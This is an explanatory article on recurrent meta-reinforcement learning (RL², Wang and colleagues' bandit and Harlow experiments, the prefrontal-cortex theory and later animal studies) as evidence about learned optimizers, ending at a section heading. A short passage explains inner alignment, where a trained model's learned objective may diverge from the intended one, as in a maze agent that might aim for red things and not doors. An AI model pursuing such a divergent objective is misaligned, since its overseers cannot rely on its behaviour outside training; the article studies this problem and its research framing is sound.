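# Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning (2016 to 2018) as early evidence about learned optimization

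## Learning inside a network's activations, and what a mesa-optimizer is

Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning is a way of training a neural network to keep learning after training ends. Researchers train the network on many related tasks, freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and then give it a new task from the same family. The network still improves at the new task. Because its weights are frozen, whatever it learns about the task must be stored in its activations, the temporary values that its units compute as it runs.

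In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI published one version of the method in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind published another in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Both groups wanted agents that could master a new task from little data. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and identified these two papers as the closest existing research had come to producing one. This made the papers' small networks (the one Wang and colleagues used for their simplest tasks had 48 hidden units) possible evidence about a safety problem.

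### Reinforcement learning with a memory

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a partially observed problem the agent receives only an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and then remembering earlier observations helps.

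*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes in the data an agent has gathered and returns a policy. People normally write that function by hand, but in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) another learning process finds it. This outer loop slowly changes a network's weights by training it over many tasks. The inner learner is whatever procedure the trained network runs to adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed. A lifetime is all the steps the network spends on a single task, which Duan and colleagues call a trial and Wang and colleagues call an episode.

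A recurrent network is a natural place to put an inner learner. It handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In symbols, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new input and the weights determine the function f. In meta-RL the input contains the current observation, the agent's last action and the reward that followed. The function f is the same at every step of every lifetime, but the hidden state depends on everything that has happened since the last reset, so the same weights can produce different actions after different histories. Duan and colleagues keep the hidden state from one attempt at a task to the next and reset it only when a new task begins. The outer loop scores the network on its reward over the whole lifetime, so exploring in the early steps is worthwhile whenever it raises later reward by more than the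 reward lost in those steps.

A newly sampled task is partially observable, because the agent sees the current state but not which task it is in. It has to infer the task from the results of its actions.

### A bandit with two arms

The simplest example is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The easiest version that Wang and colleagues used has two arms. Each gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability p, and 0 otherwise. At the start of every lifetime, the researchers draw a new p for each arm independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent then has 100 pulls.

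Before the first pull, each arm has an expected payoff of 1/2. Suppose the agent pulls the left arm and wins. A win is more likely when p is high, so Bayes' rule changes the density over p from flat to proportional to p. The left arm's expected payoff is now the integral of p² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p over the same range, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The untried right arm stays at 1/2. In general, an arm's expected payoff after w wins and l losses is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), as though it had started with one win and one loss.

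The formula doesn't depend on the order of the wins and losses. To choose the next arm optimally, the agent needs only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. Their sum gives the number of pulls made, and so the number remaining. The hidden state therefore needs to store only these four counts. The weights can stay fixed because they only have to encode how each new result changes the counts and which arm to pull for each set of counts. Such an agent learns about the arms, in the ordinary sense of "learns", without changing its weights.

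A good choice depends on how much the agent can learn from a pull as well as on the arm's expected payoff. Suppose the left arm has one win and one loss, the right arm is untried, and two pulls remain. Both arms have an expected payoff of 1/2. If the agent tries the right arm, a win raises that arm's expected payoff to 2/3 and the agent stays with it, while a loss sends the agent back to the left arm at 1/2, so the last pull is worth 7/12 on average. If the agent tries the left arm, a win raises that arm's expected payoff only to 3/5, and the last pull is worth 11/20 on average. The untried arm is the better choice because one result there changes the estimate more. A policy that gets every trade-off of this kind right, given the true distribution of tasks and everything observed so far, is Bayes-optimal. Wang and colleagues point out that computing such a policy is infeasible for all but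 a very limited set of bandits. This is one reason to train a network to approximate it.

### The supervised forerunners

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) traces learning to learn back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. It dates the first use in reinforcement learning to 1995. Recurrent meta-RL comes from a different idea, that a network can learn without changing its weights. Cotter and Conwell argued for this in 1990 in "Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn".

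Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, gave the clearest early account of this process. The weights hold a learning algorithm, and the signals circulating through the network's recurrent connections hold what it has learned about the current problem. They added that any recurrent network is already a learner of this kind, though a very poor one when its weights are random, and that ordinary gradient descent on the weights will improve it. In one experiment, the problems were the sixteen possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, such as AND and XOR. At each step the network received two inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair. The function changed every 256 steps. The error rose sharply at each change and was low again after about ten steps. That is close to the best possible, since with random inputs it takes a little over eight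 steps on average to see all four input pairs.

The three researchers also examined the network's memory cells. For the sixteen functions, they found a binary code across four cells that in effect labelled the current function. For a family of functions with three continuous parameters, the cells held three continuous values. So at least in the first case, learning a new function meant recognising which member of a familiar family it was. Beck and colleagues say that all adaptation in meta-RL can be described in the same way, as identifying the task. Much of the later disagreement was about whether this kind of recognition should count as optimization.

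Later researchers more often cite the companion paper by Hochreiter and colleagues (2001). As Wang and colleagues describe it, the network saw a new mathematical function from the same family in each lifetime and received each correct value one step late. After training, it could improve on unfamiliar functions with its weights fixed. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design whose gates control what enters and leaves its memory cells. Of the designs Younger and colleagues tested, only the LSTM fully succeeded.

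*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to images. The network had to name handwritten characters, with five different characters in each lifetime, and it again received each correct label one step late. The researchers reshuffled the labels for every lifetime, so the weights could not store which character went with which label. They trained the network on 100,000 lifetimes, then tested it on unseen characters with no further weight changes. It named 82.8% correctly on a character's second appearance and 98.1% on its tenth, compared with 57.3% and 92.4% for human participants. On the tenth appearance, a network without memory scored 19.5%, about what guessing among five labels gives, and a plain LSTM scored 62.5%. The highest-scoring network had a separate memory store attached, so the LSTM's score is better evidence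 of what a hidden state can do unaided.

All this was supervised learning, in which the network always found out the correct answer. Wang and colleagues replaced that input with the agent's last action and the reward it brought. A correct answer is equally informative whatever the network guessed. In a bandit task, however, the agent learns from a reward only about the arm it pulled. Its choices therefore determine which data it gets, so the inner learner has to explore as well as infer. The outer loop also has no correct answers to train on and has to tune the weights from the same rewards. Both 2016 groups nonetheless trained networks that came close to the performance of hand-designed bandit algorithms, and sometimes beat them.

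### What the 2019 paper meant by a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies, policies) for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the optimizing, and the cap itself runs no search.

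Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the weights. The training process is the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The trained model may sometimes run a search of its own, which makes it a mesa-optimizer. The criterion by which it ranks its options is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective emerges from training as whatever criterion happened to yield good performance. Making the two match is the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. In the paper's toy case, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to aim for doors or for red things, and no test in those mazes would show which. A maze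 with blue doors and other red objects would show the difference, because the two aims would lead the agent to different places.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on a network's internal mechanism. In the two-armed bandit with only two pulls in a lifetime, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. One network could follow this policy by estimating both arms' payoffs and picking the larger, which is a very small search. Another could have the rule built into its weights as a reflex, without estimating any payoffs. The two would behave identically, but only the first would have a claim to be a mesa-optimizer. The definition also assumes that search is what gives a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

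"Mesa" (below) is meant as the opposite of "meta" (above). A meta-optimizer's task is to produce a good optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues cite as an example Andrychowicz and colleagues' *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), in which one network learns to choose the weight updates for another. Mesa-optimization can arise on any task that searching helps to solve. Recurrent meta-RL fits neither description neatly, because its designers chose tasks to produce a learner but left training to find the algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues class it as meta-learning that tries to make use of mesa-optimization. Because the designers wanted a learner, these networks are weak evidence that optimizers arise unintentionally, even if the networks do optimize.

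The term "mesa-optimizer" replaced an older one, "daemon". *Optimization daemons*, an article probably from 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, describes how heavily optimizing a system can turn it into an optimizer itself, which the article calls a daemon. Its main example is humans, since natural selection selected for reproduction and produced creatures with goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues kept the example as an analogy, though they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and dropped the name because they thought it misleading and too suggestive of a person. The Arbital article lists small networks without recurrence among the systems that would probably never produce a daemon. The 2019 paper similarly says that recurrence makes mesa-optimizers more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute.

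Recurrent meta-RL had that feature, and its developers described the result as a learning algorithm inside a network. But "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) says only that this research "seems the closest" to producing mesa-optimizers. Evan Hubinger repeated that judgement on the podcast AXRP in 2021, adding that nobody could see inside such models well enough to know whether they were performing a search. Small networks with known tasks seem like a good place to find out. Were they simple enough to experiment on and similar enough to larger systems for the results to carry over? If so, why did safety researchers so rarely use them?

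## The experiments of 2016 to 2018

The two groups that published recurrent meta-RL in 2016 chose different kinds of task. Duan and colleagues mostly used randomly generated tasks for which people had already designed good algorithms, so they could compare the trained network with those algorithms. Wang and colleagues preferred tasks with a hidden regularity, and looked for signs that training had produced a learner suited to it. In 2018 Wang's group at DeepMind proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in the same way, and neuroscientists have since begun to test this in animals.

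### How RL² trains a learner

In each cycle of RL² training, a program draws a task, in the form of a Markov decision process, from a fixed distribution. The network then attempts the task several times, and Duan and colleagues call each attempt an episode. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, but the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same across all episodes of that task. After each action aₜ, the environment returns a reward rₜ, a new state sₜ₊₁ and a termination flag dₜ, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The network receives (sₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, dₜ) as its next input.

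The network needs the flag because its hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next. Without it, a jump back to the start would look like a consequence of the last action.

Training for discounted reward over the whole lifetime is equivalent to lowering the expected regret, which is the shortfall in reward compared with acting optimally from the first step. If different tasks call for different actions, a network that ignores its history will do badly on many of them, so training favours weights that use that history.

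The network was a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 256 units. Duan and colleagues trained it in the outer loop with trust region policy optimization, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. On the bandit tasks, they allowed up to 1,000 updates, each using a batch of 250,000 steps. The inner learner then had 10 to 500 pulls to learn a new bandit.

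### Bandits with known good solutions

The bandits had 5, 10 or 50 arms but otherwise followed the same rules as the two-armed bandit described above. Duan and colleagues compared the trained networks with several hand-designed methods.

The simplest method is greedy choice, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimated payoff. It can settle on a mediocre arm after a lucky start. Epsilon-greedy choice pulls a random arm on a small fraction of turns, which corrects some of these mistakes but wastes pulls once the best arm is clear. UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff and pulls the arm with the highest sum. The bonus is c√(2 log t / T), where t is the total number of pulls so far, T is the number of pulls of that arm and c is a constant to tune. An arm with 4 pulls gets twice the bonus of an arm with 16, so rarely pulled arms get tried again.

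Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff. Before every pull, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Poorly known arms have wide distributions, so they sometimes win. With many arms, this method explores too much. The highest of 50 uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages about 0.98, so some untried arm nearly always beats a good arm the agent has already found. Duan and colleagues also tested an optimistic variant, which takes several samples and keeps the most favourable one.

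The Gittins index is the strongest standard. It gives each arm a number, computed from that arm's record alone, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest number. The index is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be worth as much as playing the arm with the option to switch to the payment at any time. An untried arm has an index above its expected payoff of 1/2, because the agent can drop it if it turns out badly. John Gittins proved in 1979 that this policy is Bayes-optimal when the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less. Exact indices are hard to compute, so Duan and colleagues tried several published approximations and kept the best one for each setting.

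They gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins method the true distribution of payoffs, and tuned the adjustable constants of the other methods separately for each setting. The networks therefore had serious competition. These are some of the average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | UCB1 | Thompson | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
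| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned a total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. The best of k arms has an expected payoff of k/(k + 1) per pull, so an agent that knew the best arm in advance would earn 90.9 on average. RL² fell 7.4 short of that total, and the Gittins index fell 8.1 short.

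A network can beat the Gittins index on this test because the index is proven optimal only for endless, discounted play, and the test has a fixed number of pulls. On the last of 100 pulls, exploring is worthless, but the index still assigns it value. Duan and colleagues state this limit correctly, while Wang and colleagues describe the index as optimal for a fixed number of pulls. RL² trains the network directly on the fixed-length problem, so its small advantage when there are few pulls is expected. That advantage doesn't show that the network reached the true optimum.

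The networks did worse in long lifetimes. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and Gittins earned 463.7. Always pulling the best arm would have earned 490.2, so RL² fell short of that total by nearly twice as much as Gittins did.

To find the cause, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same network design to copy the Gittins method's choices. The copy performed as well as Gittins on new bandit problems. The design therefore had enough memory and computing power for a policy of that quality, and the weakness was in the outer loop.

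Copying is easier because it supplies a correct arm for each of the 500 pulls, while the RL² network had only its own rewards to learn from. A useful exploratory pull leads to a few extra wins among hundreds of later pulls, many of which would have won anyway, and the outer loop has to credit those wins to the early choice. The discount may have made this harder because Duan and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 pulls away counted for about 37% of an immediate one.

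Two networks of the same design learned different policies because one was trained on rewards and the other on examples. Knowing what such a network can compute is therefore not enough to tell what it has learned to compute. The network trained on examples matched the score of the policy it copied, but this doesn't show that it calculated anything like an index.

### Random decision processes and mazes

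In a bandit, an action has no effect on which choices come next. Duan and colleagues therefore also tried random decision processes with ten states and five actions. They drew the average reward for each state and action from a normal distribution centred on 1, and drew the transition probabilities at random. Each attempt started in the same state and lasted ten steps, and the network had between 10 and 100 attempts at each process.

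The rival methods here all plan explicitly. Posterior sampling (PSRL) extends Thompson sampling. Before each attempt, it draws one complete process from the current posterior distribution, computes the best policy for that process and follows it until the attempt ends. An optimistic version, OPSRL, favours promising draws. UCRL2 plans for the most favourable process consistent with the data. BEB adds a bonus for states and actions the agent has rarely tried. The greedy method plans for the single most probable process, and its epsilon-greedy version adds some random actions.

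With 10 attempts, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for BEB, the best rival, and 100.1 for random actions. RL² was still slightly ahead at 50 attempts, with 936.1 against 930.7 for OPSRL, but had fallen behind at 100, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

Duan and colleagues think the early lead came from exploiting sooner. There are 50 average rewards and 50 sets of transition probabilities to estimate, and ten attempts yield only 100 steps of data. An agent that tries to learn the whole process runs out of steps before it can use what it has learned. Training on short lifetimes rewards a network for settling on a good enough policy. As in the bandit experiments, longer lifetimes made outer-loop training harder. The scores show that a network with no built-in planner could match algorithms that plan, but not whether the network had learned to plan.

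The third set of tasks tested whether the method would work with images. The agent moved through a three-dimensional maze, built with software based on the video game Doom, and had to find a red target. It saw only the view in front of it. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and lost 0.04 for every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and the target's position stayed the same for two attempts, so a good agent would explore during the first and go straight to the target in the second. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 layouts and tested on 1,000 others.

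In the small mazes, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39.1. The second attempt was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. These figures come from the best of several training runs, so they reflect the method's potential more than its typical performance. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

Duan and colleagues also let the same agent make five attempts at each maze, although it had trained with only two. In the small mazes, its third, fourth and fifth attempts took between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, slightly more than the second but fewer than the first. In larger mazes, which it had not trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second, then rose to between 162 and 170 on the later ones. The agent could therefore carry a location in its hidden state for longer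 than training had required, but it used that memory less well.

### Tasks with a hidden regularity

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with advantage actor-critic, a method in which the network has two outputs. One gives the probabilities of its actions, and the other predicts how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts the weights based on the gap between the predicted and the actual reward, so an action that leads to more reward than predicted becomes more likely.

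On the two-armed bandit with independent arms, the trained network had lower regret than Thompson sampling or UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. When the two payoff probabilities always added to 1, a network trained on such pairs could use a result from one arm to estimate the other's payoff probability. Standard bandit algorithms treat the arms as independent and don't use this information.

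A harder test gave the agent a reason to choose a low-paying arm. There were 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, always paid 5, and the other nine always paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. A payment of 0.2 meant arm 2, 0.3 meant arm 3, and so on. The target changed from one lifetime to the next, but the informative arm was always the eleventh.

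On the first pull, the eleventh arm has an expected payoff of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for each of the others, so choosing it gives up 0.85 on average. The agent can then pull the target four times, for an expected total of 20.55. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others one by one, staying with the target if it finds it, averages only 11. Thompson sampling uses this second strategy even when it has the true distribution, because every possibility it draws contains a target worth 5, so the eleventh arm is never the best choice. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and the target from then on.

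This is the optimal strategy, and the outer loop found it without any built-in preference for information. But the trained network may not have needed to weigh the benefit of information against the reward given up to get it. The informative arm was always in the same position, so the weights could hold a fixed first action and a table linking each of ten rewards to one of ten arms. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues also gave the network a separate input for each possible reward value, which would make such a table simple to build. The experiment is strong evidence that training can select for exploration that sacrifices immediate reward, but much weaker evidence that the network itself evaluates exploration.

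In the restless bandits, the two arms paid off with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p changed during each lifetime, slowly in some and quickly in others. The network could tell whether p was changing slowly or quickly only from its rewards. When p changes quickly, old results become outdated sooner, so a good learner gives more weight to recent ones.

A simple formula for such learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), where V is the estimated payoff, r is the latest reward and α is the learning rate. The best fixed rate for the mixture of lifetimes was α = 0.5, which moves the estimate halfway towards each new reward and gives a reward from two pulls earlier a quarter of the latest reward's weight. The network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a learner with that fixed rate. The version of Thompson sampling in this test assumed the same rate of change in every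 lifetime, so it could not adjust to lifetimes with different rates.

Wang and colleagues then fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the network's own choices. The fit was better when they let α differ between groups of lifetimes, and the fitted rates were higher where the arms changed quickly. When they ran the same analysis on choices from a learner with a fixed rate, letting α vary did not improve the fit. So the network adjusted how strongly it responded to recent rewards while its weights were frozen. "Learning rate" describes the network's behaviour here and need not correspond to any one quantity inside it. The fit improved again when the researchers allowed for choices that the estimated values didn't explain, which suggests that the network was running something other than the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

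The last of these tasks came from animal psychology. In 1949 Harry Harlow described experiments in which a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects. Food was always under the same object, but the objects swapped sides at random. After several rounds, Harlow replaced them with a new pair. Practised monkeys had to guess in the first round with each pair, but after seeing the result they chose correctly from the second round on.

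Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The agent had to look at a central cross and then turn towards one of two photographs. Choosing one photograph earned a reward of 1, and choosing the other lost 1. The same pair appeared for up to ten rounds, on randomly chosen sides. The researchers tested the network on photographs it had never seen in training. Well-trained networks chose the rewarded photograph from the second round on, whether or not their first choice had been right.

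The network could learn an unfamiliar image's role from one result because most of the knowledge it needed was already in its weights. Over many thousands of lifetimes, the slow outer loop had trained it to recognise images, ignore their positions, and expect exactly one of the two to give a reward. Within a lifetime, it had to remember only what the two images looked like and which one gave the reward.

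Wang and colleagues also reinterpreted a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and other DeepMind researchers. An agent searched a fixed maze for a goal in one of four alcoves, and the goal's position changed between lifetimes. A recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. An agent without recurrence, which saw only the current image, did not speed up. Mirowski's group had not described this as meta-learning, but Wang and colleagues argued that meta-learning is almost certain to appear whenever reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on a series of related tasks. If they are right, inner learners can also arise in systems whose designers weren't trying to build them. Mirowski's group had, however, deliberately given the agent a memory and a goal that moved.

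### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and their co-authors (2018) modeled the brain with the same kind of network. They started from the standard account of dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in short bursts. On that account, a burst signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected. A common formula for this error is δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where V is the predicted future reward. The signal strengthens or weakens synapses, the connections between neurons, so that actions that turn out better than expected become more likely.

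Two sets of findings fit this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also encode recent actions, rewards and the values of options, as though this region had its own reinforcement learning system. Dopamine responses sometimes reflect knowledge about a task that an animal couldn't have learned just by linking its actions to their rewards.

Wang and colleagues' theory rests on three premises: the prefrontal cortex and connected deeper regions form a recurrent network that receives information about actions and rewards, dopamine slowly adjusts that network's synapses, and animals face many related tasks. They argue that these conditions together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm in the network's activity. In their account, dopamine serves as the outer loop and the pattern of prefrontal activity as the hidden state. They describe the second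 algorithm as a full reinforcement learning procedure that explores, estimates values and improves its choices.

"Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System" (2018) supported its theory with six simulations, each based on earlier experiments with animals or people. In the first, a network chose between two targets, as monkeys had in two earlier studies. A target became more likely to give a reward the longer the agent went without choosing it. The monkeys had divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each target, and so did the network. Its units also encoded the same information that other researchers had found in prefrontal neurons: the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of a choice.

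The second simulation returned to changing payoffs. People learn faster when payoffs are unstable, and one prefrontal region tracks the instability. The network also raised its effective learning rate in unstable periods, and about 37% of its units tracked how quickly the payoffs were changing. Its effective learning rates were thousands of times larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. The network's rates apply to value estimates and the outer loop's rate applies to weights, so they measure different things, but the comparison shows how much the two processes can differ in speed.

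The third simulation dealt with the puzzling dopamine responses. Monkeys looked at targets on the left or right, only one of which brought juice, and the rewarded side occasionally switched. After a monkey found that one side's reward had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other side even before it had tried that side again. The model's prediction errors followed the same pattern because they depend on the recurrent network's prediction of future reward, and the network had learned that the two sides always change together. The slow learning signal can therefore reflect knowledge held in the fast learner's activity.

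The fourth simulation used a two-step choice task in which the network behaved as a planning agent would, and the fifth repeated the Harlow task. The sixth was based on an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and a lever with a large, risky one. Blocking dopamine when a lever gave a reward made rats choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. The standard explanation is that dopamine changed the rats' synapses. Wang and colleagues built a version of the model that received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. When they raised or lowered that input, the model's choices shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights were frozen. In this version, dopamine slowly trains the network and also gives it information about each reward.

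These simulations show that one simple model can reproduce a wide range of findings, but they are weaker evidence that the brain works this way. Wang and colleagues looked for broad patterns rather than a precise match to the data, and they trained each network on the task in question or close variants of it. Any system that does well in the first task has to keep track of recent actions and rewards somehow, so finding those signals in both brains and networks doesn't establish that the two compute in the same way.

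Another difficulty is that the model's outer loop trains it by sending error signals backwards through many time steps, using information that a real synapse wouldn't have. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* (2024) partly answers this objection. It describes a recurrent network that trains by trial and error, using only the information available at each connection, and still learns how to learn in a bandit task where the better arm switches.

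### Tests in animals

The theory's central claim is that slow learning changes synapses while fast learning relies on neural activity. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex that carries information about value. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, they became better at using recent rewards to choose a side.

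Hattori and colleagues blocked synaptic change by giving some neurons a light-sensitive protein that inhibits an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive training sessions. The five treated mice took longer than five control mice to learn to use their reward history. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that had already mastered the task, and these mice still adjusted their choices from one reward to the next.

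Blocking activity had the opposite effects. When Hattori and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice before about 13% of their choices, past rewards largely stopped influencing those choices. That influence mostly returned on the following choices.

This is the most direct support for the theory so far, because it separates the two kinds of learning by intervention. It has limits, which Hattori and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The treatment blocks only one form of synaptic change, so a faster form could still contribute to learning from choice to choice. Other brain areas also take part. The silencing experiment shows that activity in this region is necessary, but the region might be reading out values that other areas compute. The mice also did not alternate sides, as the artificial networks that the team trained on the same task learned to do because an unclaimed reward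 stayed available until the agent collected it.

If slow training builds a learning algorithm into prefrontal activity, that activity should respond differently to rewards as an animal masters a new rule. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in four rats in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*. The rats collected food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. At first, the reward probabilities depended only on the port. The researchers then added a rule that each return to a port within the same patch cut that port's reward probability by 80%, and moving to another patch restored it.

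As the rats learned the rule, they increasingly left a patch right after a reward, since the next visit was less likely to be rewarded. A rat relying on recent results would have stayed. Sun and colleagues recorded from 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and estimated from their activity how strongly each rat was inclined to switch patches. Early in training, this estimate fell after a reward, but later it rose. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop sharply when the rat arrived in a new patch, before the rat knew whether it would be rewarded there.

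So the same event, a reward, now moved prefrontal activity in a different direction, as we would expect if the learning algorithm had changed. But Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, so their recordings can't show what caused the change.

Similar activity in brains and networks is weak evidence about how either one learned. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, compared monkeys with recurrent networks on a task where the better of two options switched once. In both, activity accumulated evidence across trials that the switch had happened, and it followed similar looping paths within each trial. Kim and colleagues trained their networks by supervised learning, without using reward, to copy choices based on a Bayesian model. If networks trained to imitate can resemble the prefrontal cortex this closely, the resemblance is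 not evidence that dopamine trained the cortex through reward.

Later work has challenged the role of dopamine more directly. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice to choose left or right, after which an upper or a lower port became available. One choice usually led to the upper port and the other to the lower. One port gave rewards more often than the other, and from time to time their reward rates switched. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response to the other port on the next trial, so the mice had apparently learned that a single hidden state determined the reward rates at both. This agrees with the third of the 2018 simulations.

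Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment when the mice learned whether they would get a reward. If dopamine carries information about rewards to the prefrontal cortex, extra dopamine should act like an extra reward and change the next choice, but it did not. The team calculated that the results were about 21 times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons did not affect choices either. Stimulation just after the first choice did make the mice more likely to repeat that choice, which shows that the stimulation itself worked.

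This counts against the second role that the sixth simulation gave to dopamine, at least in this task. It doesn't contradict the rest of the theory, since Wang and colleagues had allowed that the taste of a reward, or any other signal linked to it, could inform the network instead. It also suggests a simpler explanation of the two-lever experiment. The dopamine change in that experiment came soon after the choice, so ordinary strengthening or weakening of that choice might account for the rats' behaviour.

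*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports a similar separation in mice. Dopamine release matched the prediction errors of an animal that infers the hidden state of its task, but those errors did little to help predict the mice's choices. The recordings began after about ten days of preliminary training, so they can't show whether dopamine mattered more while the mice were first learning.

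Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain their results with a different model. A recurrent network, representing the cortex, learns only to predict what the animal will observe next. A second, non-recurrent network, representing the deeper regions called the basal ganglia, learns from dopamine which action to take given the cortex's activity. With all the weights frozen, the combined model still adapted its choices when the ports exchanged roles, and simulated stimulation at the time of the outcome did not affect the next choice.

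In this model, as in that of Wang and colleagues, rewards change an experienced animal's choices by changing its neural activity. But reward never trains the recurrent part of the Blanco-Pozo model. That part infers which state the task is in, and a fixed rule, learned earlier, maps that state to an action. The bandit networks of 2016 might work in much the same way, keeping a summary of past results and applying a fixed rule to it, even though reward alone trained all of their weights.

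## Two readings of the results: learned optimizers or ordinary policies with memory

There are two ways to describe a network that keeps a summary of past results and applies a fixed rule to it. On the optimizer reading, reinforcement learning has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, so the network is a learned optimizer or close to one. On the policy reading, reinforcement learning has produced an ordinary policy for a problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and any good policy for such a problem uses memory.

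In August 2020, people working on AI safety argued online over the two readings, prompted by an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of the 2016 and 2018 papers from Wang's group. Botvinick recalled that the group had started with one learning algorithm and that another had emerged as if out of thin air. Some people concluded that mesa-optimizers were common and hard to avoid. Others replied that elementary theory predicted the whole result. Several people who had first called the result important evidence softened that judgement as the debate went on.

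### The case for a learned optimizer

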